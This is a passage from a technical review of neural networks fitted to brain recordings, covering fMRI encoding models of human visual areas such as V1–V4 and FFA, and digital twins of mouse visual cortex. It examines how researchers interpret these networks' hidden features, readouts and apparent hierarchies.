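where N is the activity of the area's layer for feature c at time τ and position (x, y). The feature weights w(c) can be positive or negative. The spatial mask m(x, y) and the time profile h(τ) cannot be negative, and the three values of h add up to 1. Suppose that a feature has strengths of 2, 4 and 0 at the three time steps inside the voxel's mask, and that h is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The weighted average is 2.5. If the voxel's weight for this feature is −0.4, the feature lowers the predicted response by 1. All three parts can be plotted separately, which is why Seeliger and colleagues chose this form.

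### Filters, maps and delays

The first filter learned to pick out edges. When this stage had two filters, one carried brightness and the other edges. The V1 layer has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 positions and 7 time steps. Many look like striped Gabor patches, and several drift over time, as a filter for motion would.

These filters show that a network can learn sensible features even from fMRI, but they are weaker evidence about V1 itself. Networks trained to recognise objects learn striped filters too, without any brain data, and the V1 layer in this network also has to supply all the information used for the later areas.

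The spatial masks have better support because the researchers could check them against a separate experiment. When they plotted the centre of each voxel's mask on the cortex, they got a retinotopic map, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Such maps reverse direction at the borders between V1, V2 and V3. The reversals in the fitted maps lined up with borders from a standard mapping session, in which the participant watched rotating wedges and expanding rings. The masks also grew larger away from the centre of gaze, as expected.

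The time profiles peaked later in areas further along the visual pathway, which matches earlier findings about blood flow. The profiles probably measure mostly blood flow, since signals pass between neighbouring areas in far less than the 0.7 seconds between scans. The maps and delays both come from the readout, so they show where and when a voxel responds but not how the layers turn the film into features.

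The feature weights are harder to trust. For any V1 filter, the researchers can colour each voxel by its weight to map where in V1 that feature matters. To test whether these maps are stable, they trained the network five times and compared all 5 × 64 filters with one another, along with their weights for about 1,000 V1 voxels. Filters with very similar weight maps always looked alike, but filters that looked alike often had different weight maps.

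This could happen if several of the 64 filters overlap, because a voxel's signal can then come from one filter or equally well from a combination of three. Whatever the cause, the weight map for a vertical edge filter from a single run does not reliably show sensitivity to vertical edges. Seeliger and colleagues could run this check only in V1, because the filters in later layers act on other features and cannot be compared as pictures.

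For the later areas, the researchers computed preferred stimuli for voxels whose predictions correlated with the test data at more than 0.4. In V1, V2 and V3, these were small moving ripples inside each voxel's receptive field. In MT, they were large round fields of overlapping ripples. In FFA, they were similar fields with circular gaps, and no face appeared. The researchers call the FFA and MT results difficult to interpret and present them as a demonstration of the method.

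Some of the difficulty comes from the search, which at first filled the whole frame with moving bars at 45 degrees. The films were square, and the diagonal of a square is 1.41 times as long as its side, so diagonal bars fit the most energy into the picture. The researchers removed the artefact by retraining the network on films seen through a circular window. They warn that the network's small square filters can cause the same bias at a finer scale, which a circular window does not correct.

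The search objective may also have kept faces from appearing in the results. It rewarded a strong response in one voxel and penalised responses in all the other voxels of the same area. If every FFA voxel prefers faces, a face activates them all and incurs the penalty, so the search favours whatever distinguishes one voxel from its neighbours. Repeating the search without the penalty would be a simple test of this.

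### Does the FFA layer compute anything about faces?

Seeliger and colleagues also simulated the classic experiment that identifies FFA. They gave the network 90 short clips from the test films, 45 showing a face from the front and 45 showing no face. FFA was the only area in which the predicted responses of individual voxels differed significantly between the two sets. They then trained a classifier to detect faces from each layer's activity. It did best with the FFA layer and generally did better with later layers than with earlier ones.

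This result follows almost entirely from a good fit. Real FFA voxels respond more to faces, and the FFA layer was trained to predict them. Any model that predicts these voxels well on new film must give higher values for clips with faces, whatever it computes in between. Each voxel's predicted response is a weighted sum of the layer's features, so we should expect a classifier to find faces in those features too.

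The MT layer sits at the same depth as the FFA layer and receives the same input from V3, yet it separated faces from other clips less well. Depth alone therefore does not produce the selectivity, so it must come from fitting the FFA recordings. But the network could have learned many different rules from those recordings. In a television drama, a frontal face usually appears in close-up, as a large smooth shape near the centre of the frame with little camera movement, so a network that detected close-ups would also pass this test. Clips with small faces, faces away from the centre or close-ups of other round objects would distinguish face detection from close-up detection, and could easily be run on the fitted network.

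Seeliger and colleagues compared fitted features with task-optimised ones using R(2+1)D, a network built to recognise human actions in videos. They kept the trained features in one copy and fitted another copy entirely to the brain data. The two performed similarly across about 15,000 voxels, though the fitted copy did slightly better, mainly in early visual areas and in some higher ones. Both copies predicted each voxel from whichever layer worked best for it. The comparison therefore supports learning features from fMRI but did not test the arrangement with one layer per area, which the researchers had imposed by hand.

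### Do the recordings require a hierarchy?

In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network must build its features in stages to predict brain activity accurately. Earlier findings had long suggested that it must, because the early layers of task-optimised networks best predict V1 and their deeper layers best predict later areas. Many researchers took this as a sign that the brain also builds its features in stages.

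St-Yves and colleagues begin by separating three meanings of "hierarchy":

- In a compositional hierarchy, features in later areas take more nonlinear steps to compute than features in earlier areas.
- In an entailment hierarchy, the features of earlier areas are necessary ingredients for those of later areas, so a good model of V4 must contain a good model of V1.
- In an integration hierarchy, voxels in later areas pool over larger parts of the image.

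None of these implies the others. For example, two units can both be a single step from the pixels even though one pools over a larger region.

The researchers fitted two kinds of network to the Natural Scenes Dataset, using about 213,000 trials and 29,597 voxels in V1 to V4. The single-branch network has one stack of layers shared by all four areas, while the multi-branch network has four separate stacks, each trained on one area alone. In both, a voxel's readout can draw on layers throughout its stack, so either network could learn a hierarchy if that helped predict the voxels' responses.

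Both networks take their first two layers from AlexNet, an older network trained to classify photographs, and the researchers kept these layers fixed in the main training. The findings about hierarchy therefore concern what the networks learn on top of a shared set of simple features. Starting the first two layers from random weights also worked, but slightly less well.

The single-branch network predicted about 80% of voxels better than the full AlexNet did, and it was also more accurate on artificial images such as gratings and noise. The fitted networks explained an average of 37% to 78% of the explainable variance in each area, depending on the person and the area. The single-branch and multi-branch networks were almost equally accurate in V1, V2 and V3, but in V4 the multi-branch network was more accurate for 68% of voxels. The multi-branch network has more adjustable weights, and when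 the researchers made the networks the same size, neither design had a clear advantage.

To test for a compositional hierarchy, they measured how much each area depends on the lower half of the layers. They zeroed the readout weights from that half and computed the share of the explained variance that disappeared,

unique share = (ρ² − ρ²_top) / ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the full model's predictions and the recordings, and ρ_top is the correlation using only the upper half. If ρ is 0.5 and ρ_top is 0.4, the lower half contributes (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.25, or 36%, that the upper half cannot replace. In a compositional hierarchy this share should fall from V1 to V4.

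To test for entailment, the researchers trained a network on one area, froze its features, and fitted new readouts for the other areas. If V4 depends on V1's features, a network trained on V4 should predict V1 well, while a network trained on V1 should predict V4 poorly. They summarised this asymmetry in an index that is 1 for strict entailment and 0 when transfer works equally well or equally badly in both directions.

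A single-branch network mixes the features for all areas in one stack, so the researchers first had to separate the features by area. They trained four new networks to reproduce the original network's predictions, one each for V1, V2, V3 and V4, and the copies matched those predictions almost perfectly. They did the same for AlexNet.

| Test | AlexNet | Single-branch | Multi-branch |
|---|---|---|---|
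| Unique share of the lower layers, V1 to V4 | Falls from about 60% to 30% | Falls from about 60% to 30% | About 75% in V1 to V3, above 90% in V4 |
| Entailment index | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Receptive fields grow from V1 to V4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The multi-branch network predicts all four areas without a compositional hierarchy and with little sign of entailment. Its design allowed for a hierarchy, since separate branches could hold AlexNet's hierarchical features almost perfectly in the imitation step. When trained on the brain data, the branches learned a different solution that predicted just as well.

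St-Yves and colleagues attribute the hierarchy in the single-branch network to its architecture. Receptive fields grow from V1 to V4, and in a single stack only the deeper layers have large receptive fields. The network therefore has to represent V4's features in deep layers, which build on the shallow ones whether or not predicting V4 requires it. A researcher who looked only at this network would find the textbook order of areas and could easily conclude that it came from the brain.

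The result does not show that the brain lacks a hierarchy. If the multi-branch network described real anatomy, a person could lose V1 and keep normal activity in V2, V3 and V4. But in monkeys, switching off V1 greatly reduces activity in all three. The fMRI responses also combine the first sweep of signals from the eye with later feedback from higher areas. This feedback could make V1's responses look more like V4's and hide a hierarchy that exists in the first tenth of a second. St-Yves and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on faster recordings.

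They also ran the transfer test directly on the recordings, rather than on a model's predictions, and obtained an index of 0.0. They warn that noise makes this number hard to interpret. V4 supplied fewer than half as many voxels as V1, for instance, so a network trained on V4 may transfer badly only because it had less to learn from.

The two fitted networks make slightly different predictions. Their outputs correlate very highly, more so with each other than with AlexNet's, but the small differences are enough to change the entailment index from 0.9 to 0.3. Better recordings might therefore favour one of the networks. The current recordings favour neither at the present level of accuracy, with at least a fifth of the explainable variance still unexplained.

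This weakens a proposal by Seeliger and colleagues, who suggest building networks with different connections between areas and keeping the one that explains the most variance. For V1 to V4, two very different wiring diagrams performed nearly equally well. Gokce and colleagues found a similar convergence among task-optimised networks. Architecture made a large difference to how well networks predicted brain responses when they had little training, but most architectures performed similarly with enough images and computing power, including transformers and a recurrent network designed to resemble the visual system.

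### A separate network for each category-selective area

In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained a separate network for each of four areas, which avoids the question of how the areas connect. The areas were FFA, the extrastriate body area (EBA), the visual word form area (VWFA), which responds to written words, and the retrosplenial cortex (RSC), which responds to places. All four networks had the same architecture, started from random weights and learned from the same 35,000 photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset, so any systematic difference between them must come from the brain responses. Studies that compare task-optimised networks rarely have this control, because networks that learn different tasks, such as recognising faces or objects, are usually trained on different images as well.

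The core has eight convolutional layers and applies every filter at eight orientations, so the network does not need to learn the same edge or curve separately for each angle. The median correlation with held-out responses was about 65% of the noise ceiling, which corresponds to roughly 42% of the explainable variance. AlexNet's features did about equally well. The fitted features also carried over to new people, where their advantage over AlexNet's was clearer. Khosla and Wehbe froze the core, which had been trained on four participants, and fitted only new readouts for four others. With 100 images per person, the FFA, EBA and RSC networks reached more than 78% of their final accuracy, compared with 60 to 67% for AlexNet.

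The researchers used network dissection, a method from computer vision, to name what each voxel's model responds to. They discarded the voxel's spatial mask and applied its feature weights at every position of a new photograph, which gives a map of where the voxel's preferred features occur. They kept the strongest 1% of activations and compared these regions with labels for objects, parts of objects and materials. They measured agreement by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. If the active region covers 500 pixels, the heads in the picture cover 700 and the two overlap in 200, the score is 200 / 1,000 = 0.2.

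Across 36,500 photographs, the label that best matched FFA was "head", with a median score of 0.125 and scores up to 0.20 for some voxels. The labels did not include "face". The best head detector in AlexNet scored 0.15. The top label was "signboard" for VWFA and "person" for EBA, and many RSC voxels matched "window". Networks with random weights matched only things like sky, grass and road, which can be picked out by colour alone.

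The scores also agree with an independent experiment in which the same participants viewed separate pictures of faces, bodies, words and places in the scanner. Some voxels in EBA and VWFA prefer faces, and this measured preference tended to be stronger in voxels whose models matched "head" more closely, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7.

Khosla and Wehbe count a voxel as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. Two regions of 1,000 pixels reach that score by sharing only 77 pixels. That overlap is well above chance for something as small as a head in a photograph of a room, but the word "detector" suggests more precision than the threshold requires.

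The main limitation for reading the network is that this analysis examines only the voxel models at the output, not the eight layers that turn pixels into a response to heads. Each voxel model is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, so the labels describe selectivity. They are more informative than a list of the pictures that produce the strongest responses, because they locate the cause within the picture. Each area has its own network, so there is no reason to expect the early layers of the FFA network to resemble V1 or V2.

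The computed preferred stimuli fit the labels. Images for FFA voxels contain large circles with smaller ones inside, somewhat like a face. Images for EBA contain long curved shapes, images for VWFA contain strokes like parts of letters, and images for RSC contain rectangles like windows. Khosla and Wehbe used no generative prior, only small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale during the search. They point to an earlier study that did use one, in which many preferred images for FFA contained dogs. This may be because the standard set of training photographs has 120 breeds of dog and no category for people. Khosla and Wehbe did not show their images to anyone in a scanner.

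### Training without faces

If FFA's response depended only on whether a face is present, a network could learn to predict it by learning to detect faces. To test this, Khosla and Wehbe removed every photograph labelled as containing a person and retrained the FFA and EBA networks on the remaining 17,325 of 35,000 photographs.

The preference for heads persisted. The median score fell from about 0.13 to 0.08, but 1,935 FFA voxels still matched "head" best, compared with 2,192 before. The network also predicted responses to photographs with and without people about equally well. Removing all animals too, which left 12,559 photographs, gave similar results. The preferred stimuli for FFA voxels became concentric circles, a pattern known to activate the real FFA strongly.

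Khosla and Wehbe conclude that these areas act as domain-general filters. In their view, FFA constantly filters the image for certain visual patterns. Faces contain these patterns most strongly, but clocks, plates and other objects contain them to some degree. The network learned the patterns from the weaker responses to these objects, then applied them to faces.

The experiment rules out a simple on-off face detector. If FFA gave the same response to everything except faces, the network could not have learned from the remaining photographs what FFA responds to most strongly. FFA's responses to other objects must therefore carry information about its response to faces.

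It is less clear that the filter is general. Suppose a voxel's response is 3 to a clock and 9 to a face. These responses could come from a general filter for round shapes with dark spots, or from circuitry specialised for faces that responds weakly to clocks because clocks look a little like faces. A network trained on responses to clocks could predict the responses to faces in either case. The people scanned for the training data had also seen faces all their lives, as the researchers point out, so the experiment cannot show that face selectivity develops without experience of faces.

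Correlation can also miss a special response to faces. If FFA added the same extra response to every photograph of a real face, a network that missed it would underestimate the response to all of them, but its correlation across photographs of people would not change. The size of that underestimate would be a better test of whether FFA does something special for faces, and a small one would support the domain-general account.

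The network trained without people suggests that the FFA models have learned, at least in part, to respond to concentric round shapes. The dissection could not show this directly, because its dictionary has no label for such shapes. A voxel that responds to them would match "head" best, because heads are the most common things in the photographs that have them. Khosla and Wehbe argue that FFA voxels respond to whole faces, because a preference for simpler features such as eyes or skin would have shown up under those labels. This reasoning only rules out features that the dictionary includes.

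### Identities, letters, poses and rooms

Responding to faces is different from telling them apart. To find out what other information the predicted responses contain, Khosla and Wehbe used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the output of a frozen network. They trained the probes on four tasks that the networks had never encountered, using the 512 best-predicted voxels from each area's network.

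The first task was to identify 20 celebrities from photographs. The FFA network's predicted responses gave 85% accuracy, compared with 79 to 80% for the other three areas' networks and 78% for features from a network trained on a million labelled photographs. A network built for face recognition reached 96%. Each of the other three areas' networks was also the best of the four at the task that matches its area's supposed role (letters for VWFA, body poses for EBA and room layout for RSC). The VWFA network's lead on letters was small, and the EBA network did worse on body poses than the network trained on labelled photographs.

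For all four areas, the network fitted to that area did better than the others on the expected task, with the same training images and number of voxels. This pattern is more convincing than any single score, which could be due to luck. The recordings evidently contain information that distinguishes members of an area's preferred category.

The FFA network scores only about five points higher than the network fitted to a place area. Guessing among 20 people gives 5% correct, and the place-area network achieves most of the FFA network's improvement over that. Hair, skin tone or the background of the photographs may account for much of the improvement the two networks share. A probe also shows only that the information is available to a linear classifier, not that later areas use it or that the FFA network and the brain extract it by the same steps.

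### Models of the whole visual cortex

Choosing the areas in advance could bias the study toward the expected answer, so Khosla and Wehbe also trained a single network on 28,910 voxels across the higher part of the ventral stream, the pathway that supports recognition. They gave it no information about areas or categories. Using dissection, they again found units for heads, signboards and skin, and also for food, a preference that other groups had recently reported. A few units matched sky or windows, but none matched the many other concepts in the dictionary, such as cars, chairs or doors.

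The results suggest that researchers may already know all the main categories this part of the brain is selective for. The evidence for the categories found is good, since they emerged without researchers looking for them. The evidence that there are no other main categories is weaker, because an analysis of single voxels would miss a preference that is spread over many voxels or belongs to only a few neurons within each voxel. The network also cannot learn about things that rarely occur in the photographs, and dissection cannot find a pattern that has no label.

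In *Deep Neural Encoder-Decoder Model to Relate fMRI Brain Activity with Naturalistic Stimuli*, David, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one network end to end both to predict fMRI from film frames and to reconstruct the frames from fMRI. They used saliency maps to trace the reconstructions back to brain regions, and found that the middle occipital area, the fusiform area and the cortex around the calcarine sulcus, where V1 lies, contributed most. The maps show which recordings the decoder relies on, but not which features the network computes from the film.

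Many of the largest models of human visual cortex take their features from pretrained networks, and the same methods produce similar pictures for them. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, computed preferred images for one such model, which covers the whole cortex. The images became coarser and more complex from V1 to V4. Those for FFA looked like faces, and those for MT contained streaks like frozen motion, although the search used only still images. A network can therefore produce the expected pictures without learning its features from brain data, so the pictures in Khosla and Wehbe's study are weak evidence that their network's hidden layers are brain-like.

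Bladon and Bent also found that the predicted FFA response to the optimised images was about four times as large as the response to a photograph of a face. They took this as a sign that the search had found artificial super-stimuli instead of typical examples. Testing such images requires showing them to people in a scanner. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports such a test for another model with pretrained features, and the images reliably activated the regions they were designed for. This confirms the model's selectivity at the level of whole regions, but the model's features were learned through object recognition.

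The readout may matter as much as the features. A fixed spatial mask suits V1, where a voxel responds to one part of the visual field, but a face area can respond to faces in many positions. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) replaces the mask with attention, so that where each area takes its input from depends on the image. This markedly improved predictions with several sets of pretrained features, and the researchers propose the model as a candidate mechanism for how the brain routes information to category-selective areas. The improvement is good evidence that the source of the input changes with the image. But other forms of routing could predict the responses equally well, and the tie between single-branch and multi-branch networks is a reason to compare several forms before choosing one as the mechanism.

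*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes an automated search that writes an encoding model as a program, without learned features. After 600 rounds on recordings from five people who viewed 25,052 images, the program had 865 lines and computed 9,996 features using 14 explicit operations. Anyone can read how it arrives at a prediction, which is not true of the fitted networks. It predicts early visual cortex as well as AlexNet does, but it does less well in the ventral areas, which include FFA and its neighbours. The contribution of each operation changes systematically from early to late areas, even though the search had no anatomical labels.

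## What do digital twins of mouse visual cortex represent inside?

Calcium imaging of the mouse visual cortex records thousands of individual neurons per session, whereas fMRI does not resolve single neurons. Networks fitted to these recordings predict the responses of single neurons well enough that several groups have begun to study the networks' hidden layers, often with the methods physiologists use on the cortex.

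### One core for many mice

The best-known of these digital twins is the network of Wang and colleagues. They call it a foundation model, because they train it once on a large and varied dataset and then adapt it to new animals. It has four parts:

- The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out how the monitor looked from the mouse's position.
- The modulation module turns running and pupil size into signals about the animal's state.
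- The core combines the video with these signals. It applies convolutions over space and time, followed by a recurrent layer that carries information from one moment to the next.
- The readout takes the core's 512 features at a single position, the centre of a neuron's receptive field, and adds them up with weights private to that neuron.

Wang and colleagues credit most of their network's advantage over earlier models to its larger training set. Removing the perspective module lowered prediction accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the modulation module lowered it by 2.8%. Replacing the convolutions over space and time with convolutions over space alone lowered it by only 0.88%, so the early layers could handle time quite differently with almost no effect on accuracy.

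Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, recorded from six visual areas. After adapting the network to new mice with natural videos only, they tested it on five unfamiliar kinds of stimulus: still photographs, drifting Gabor patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of randomly moving dots. For the Gabor patches, the adapted network reached a median normalised correlation above 0.55 with 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to video, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

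The researchers also measured the tuning of about 30,000 neurons in both the animal and the network. The two estimates of preferred orientation typically differed by 4 degrees for the 11% with the strongest orientation tuning in the network, and by 7 degrees for the top 43%. Ding and colleagues relied on this ability to generalise when they measured invariance in the MICrONS neurons, which nobody can record again.

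These tests make it unlikely that the network has learned only patterns specific to natural videos. It seems to approximate the neurons' responses to a wide range of images. But the tests do not show whether the core takes the same computational steps as the cortex.

### Predicting anatomy from the readout weights

Wang and colleagues used the MICrONS dataset to compare the fitted network with the anatomy of the same neurons. They kept the core frozen and fitted a position and 512 feature weights for each neuron. The positions formed a map of the visual field that reversed at the edge of V1, as it does in real mice.

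Wang and colleagues treat each neuron's feature weights as a barcode for its function, much as Klindt and colleagues had proposed. A linear classifier using only these weights identified a neuron's visual area with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among four areas. It also sorted neurons into 11 cell types that anatomists had defined by shape, with 32% accuracy compared with 9% for guessing.

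Depth does not fully explain the result for cell types. The types lie at different depths, and recording noise varies with depth, so a barcode might reflect a neuron's depth through the noise. But a classifier that received both the depth and the barcode did significantly better than one that received only the depth. This test does not show how much of the 32% the barcode adds.

Barcodes also predict which neurons form synapses with each other, even after accounting for how close their branches are. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports that excitatory neurons with similar responses to natural videos tend to connect, both within and between areas, so a barcode that describes a neuron's responses well should help predict its connections.

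The anatomical results are valuable because the network received no anatomical data in training. They show that the barcodes capture real differences between neurons. They do not show that the 512 core features exist in the cortex, because the features can be mixed without changing any prediction. If c is the list of core features, w a neuron's weights and M any invertible table of mixing coefficients, then

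w · c = (M⁻ᵀ w) · (M c)

The mixed features M c differ from the originals, yet every neuron's predicted response stays the same. A linear classifier can also undo the mixing, so if its weights are not penalized, the new barcodes would predict anatomy as well as the old ones. The test therefore provides evidence about the set of functions the core can express, but little evidence about the individual features.

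### Recording from the core

In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) examined those individual features. They showed drifting gratings and moving fields of dots and lines to Wang and colleagues' network, sampled 2,000 hidden units from each layer they studied, and compared these units with published recordings from the mouse retina and V1.

In the early convolutional layers, one group of units responded strongly to every stimulus. Bertram and colleagues traced it to padding, the artificial border that a convolutional layer adds around an image so that its filters can be applied at the edges. The group disappeared when they sampled only units from the middle of the image. These units are therefore an artifact of the software and don't correspond to a cell type, and the retina has no such unselective cells.

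The recurrent layer was the first to separate the kinds of stimulus clearly. Its activity also changed over time depending on the stimulus, but in simpler patterns than those in the retina or V1. In the readout stage, the features fell into tight clusters, one for each feature map, with less variation within a cluster than among neurons of one biological type. The final weighted sum blends these clusters into a continuous range of predicted responses like that of real neurons.

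Some of these differences follow from the design. Units in the same feature map share one filter, so they should respond alike to a grating that fills the screen. All the recordings came from the cortex, so nothing in the training pushed the early layers to resemble the retina. The unrealistic responses over time are harder to dismiss, because the recordings did constrain how the output changes from moment to moment. Bertram and colleagues suggest that such networks may work more like other foundation models than like brains. They studied only this one model, so the similarity to other foundation models is a conjecture.

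### Eight networks trained on the same recordings

Lima and colleagues compared networks fitted to the same recordings, which shows how much the hidden layers can vary. The recordings came from V1 in three mice running freely in an arena. Each network receives five video frames, 48 milliseconds apart. A visual encoder turns each frame into 108 numbers, a recurrent layer of 512 units combines the five frames, and a separate readout for each mouse predicts the neurons' next responses.

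Lima and colleagues trained eight network designs with the same data and objective, three times each from different random seeds. The designs differed only in their visual encoder. One encoder was a small convolutional network from an earlier model of mouse visual cortex, and the other seven were adapted from computer vision.

They then applied linear probes to the hidden units h of each frozen network. A probe computes one score for each possible label k:

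sₖ = vₖ · h + bₖ

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only v and b, so the probe can use any information available in a weighted sum of the hidden units, but it cannot compute much itself.

The orientation probe used the 108 encoder outputs to sort gratings into eight ranges of orientation. The contrast probe used the recurrent units to detect a faint Gabor patch in noise, and the motion probe used them to tell which of two directions a field of dots was moving in. Guessing would score 0.125 on orientation and 0.5 on the other two. The contrast and motion scores are averages over easy and hard versions of each task.

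| Visual encoder | Correlation with neurons | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| Earlier mouse model | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| ResNet | 0.484 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.515 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.505 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 0.548 | 0.880 | 0.514 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
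| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.704 | 0.510 |

Networks that predicted the neurons better also tended to do better on the probes. Across the eight designs, probe performance correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation was not quite significant. Without ShuffleNet, the worst predictor, the contrast and orientation correlations fall to about 0.71 and 0.68, which would not be significant with seven designs. Lima and colleagues describe the correlations as trends within one family of related networks.

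The exceptions are two pairs of models that predict the neurons almost equally well but differ on other scores. SqueezeNet and the earlier mouse model have prediction scores of 0.533 and 0.527, but orientation scores of 0.614 and 0.776. The size of this orientation gap is uncertain because SqueezeNet's three training runs differed considerably. AlexNet and RegNet have prediction scores of 0.458 and 0.461. RegNet is much better on orientation, while AlexNet is better on motion, so we cannot explain the difference by saying that one simply has richer features.

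Information can be present even when a linear probe scores low. For example, a probe might be trained to tell vertical stripes from a blank screen using E and O, the outputs of the complex cell's two filters. If the stripes can fall in any position, E and O are positive as often as negative, so no weighted sum of them separates the two cases reliably, but E² + O² separates them perfectly. The recurrent layer that follows the encoder is nonlinear, so it could extract an orientation that the linear probe misses. The motion scores are also limited because the probe used the recurrent units' state from only the last five frames of each 80-frame clip.

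A high score does not mean that the network uses the information either. Researchers could test this by removing the direction vₖ from the hidden activity and checking whether the predicted responses change. They could also run the probes on untrained encoders as a baseline, because even random filters respond differently to different orientations.

### Tuning of single units

Lima and colleagues next treated each of the 108 encoder outputs as if it were a neuron and measured its tuning to gratings. Their index of orientation selectivity is

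gOSI = | Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ) | / Σ r(θ)

where r(θ) is the response to orientation θ after subtracting the unit's smallest response. Each response acts as an arrow whose direction is twice the orientation, because a grating turned by 180 degrees is the same grating. If a unit's responses to 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 4, 1, 0 and 1, the two arrows of length 1 cancel. The remaining length is 4 out of a total of 6, so the index is 0.67.

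The index averaged about 0.30 across networks, and most units preferred coarse stripes. Both findings are broadly compatible with mouse V1. However, subtracting the smallest response inflates the index. A unit that responds with 10 to one orientation and 9 to all the others scores the same as one that responds with 1 and 0. The encoder outputs can also be negative, unlike firing rates, and Lima and colleagues caution against matching these outputs to neurons one to one.

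Tuning explained some of the probe results but not others. The probe score for contrast had a correlation of 0.83 with the contrast at which units reached half their maximum response, but the probe score for orientation had a correlation of only 0.31 with the selectivity index. A probe can combine many weakly tuned units, so a network may carry precise information about orientation even if few of its units look like orientation detectors.

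### How activity spreads over dimensions

The third measurement describes all the hidden units together. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the population's activity varies most, then the next strongest direction at right angles to it, and so on. The variances along these directions form the eigenspectrum. In mouse V1 they fall off roughly as a power law,

λₖ ∝ k^(−α)

where λₖ is the variance along the kth direction. With an exponent α of 1, the hundredth direction has a tenth of the variance of the tenth. With an exponent of 2, it has only a hundredth. A smaller exponent therefore means that the activity spreads over more dimensions.

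Lima and colleagues measured the exponent α in the recurrent layer for 5,000 video clips. Networks that predicted neural activity better had smaller exponents, with a correlation of −0.81. This brought them closer to the value of about 1 reported for V1, though the exponents were generally still larger.

This makes the hidden activity of the better predictors more like V1's in one respect. But the exponent describes only how the variance is distributed and does not identify the features, so two populations with entirely different tuning can have the same exponent.

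*Beyond Single Neurons* (Liscai, Luconi and colleagues, 2025) measured the exponent of the predicted responses instead of the hidden units, and found the opposite error. In an earlier experiment, the responses of mouse V1 to photographs had an exponent of 1.04. The predictions of a network fitted to the MICrONS recordings had an exponent of 0.82 for the same kind of images, so they spread over too many dimensions. The two studies used different networks and stimuli. Both results could also hold for a single network, because a readout can amplify weak dimensions of the hidden activity.

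In theory, if the stimuli vary along d dimensions, the population's response changes smoothly with the stimulus only if the exponent α exceeds 1 + 2/d. This threshold is 1.5 for four dimensions and close to 1 for photographs, which vary along very many. Below it, tiny changes in the image can produce large changes in the response. Liscai and colleagues call such a representation non-differentiable. The term describes what would happen if the trend continued with unlimited neurons, since a network of this kind always computes a continuous function.

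Training only on reliable neurons raised the correlation between their predicted and average responses by 36.7% but left the exponent unchanged. Results were similar with another dataset and with a transformer. Training the network to match the correlations between neurons raised the exponent to 0.93 but made its predictions for single neurons much worse.

Dropout did help. It switches off random units during training, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. With 40% of units switched off at a time, the exponent for photographs rose to 1.06. That match alone proves little, because several dropout rates were tried. Stronger evidence is that the same network also passed the threshold for the other types of stimulus, except gratings. However, dropout made predictions for single neurons less accurate, so a researcher who picks the network with the best prediction score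 would reject the one with the more realistic population response.

Liscai and colleagues also tested whether the network reproduces differences between visual areas. In mice, a linear classifier identifies objects best from activity in area AL, followed by LM, V1 and RL. In the standard network, the classifier did about equally well with all four areas. In networks with enough dropout, LM, V1 and RL came out in the right order, but AL came last. AL may have come last partly because it supplied only 4,734 of the recorded units, compared with 83,222 for V1. Training a separate network for each area did not produce the right order either.

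Luconi, Liscai and colleagues pursued this problem in *Anatomically inspired digital twins capture hierarchical object representations in visual cortex* (2025) by building anatomical knowledge into the network, as the title indicates. Lima and colleagues cite the paper as an example of using twins to study more than prediction. Such a hierarchy should be interpreted with care, because in the fMRI networks of St-Yves and colleagues the architecture produced an order of areas that the recordings did not require. A hierarchy in an anatomically designed twin is good evidence that the design is compatible with the data. To show that the data favour that design, researchers would need to compare it with equally flexible designs that connect the areas differently.

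### Do the barcodes recur?

If barcodes are to define types of neuron, a second training run should group the same neurons together. Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, tested this on V1 recordings from seven mice. They trained each network three times from different random weights, sorted the neurons into between 5 and 100 clusters by their feature weights, and compared the clusters with the adjusted Rand index:

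ARI = (agreement − chance agreement) / (maximum agreement − chance agreement)

Agreement depends on how many pairs of neurons both runs put in the same cluster. An index of 1 means the clusters are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

The older readout of Klindt and colleagues, with a spatial mask for each neuron, gave more consistent clusters than the newer readout, which reads from a single position, but the newer one predicted responses better. Turishcheva and colleagues suspected that the difference in consistency came from the penalty on the size of the weights, which the newer networks apply weakly or not at all. When they strengthened the penalty, two-dimensional plots of the barcodes showed neat islands that looked like cell types, but the islands did not contain the same neurons from one run to the next. The penalty had forced many weights to zero,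 but not consistently.

A penalty that adapts to each neuron made the clusters more consistent than either readout had, without reducing accuracy, though the agreement was still not high. The researchers could also remove a third to a half of the core's output channels without hurting predictions. This suggests that many features are redundant, so that two neurons with the same function can end up with very different barcodes.

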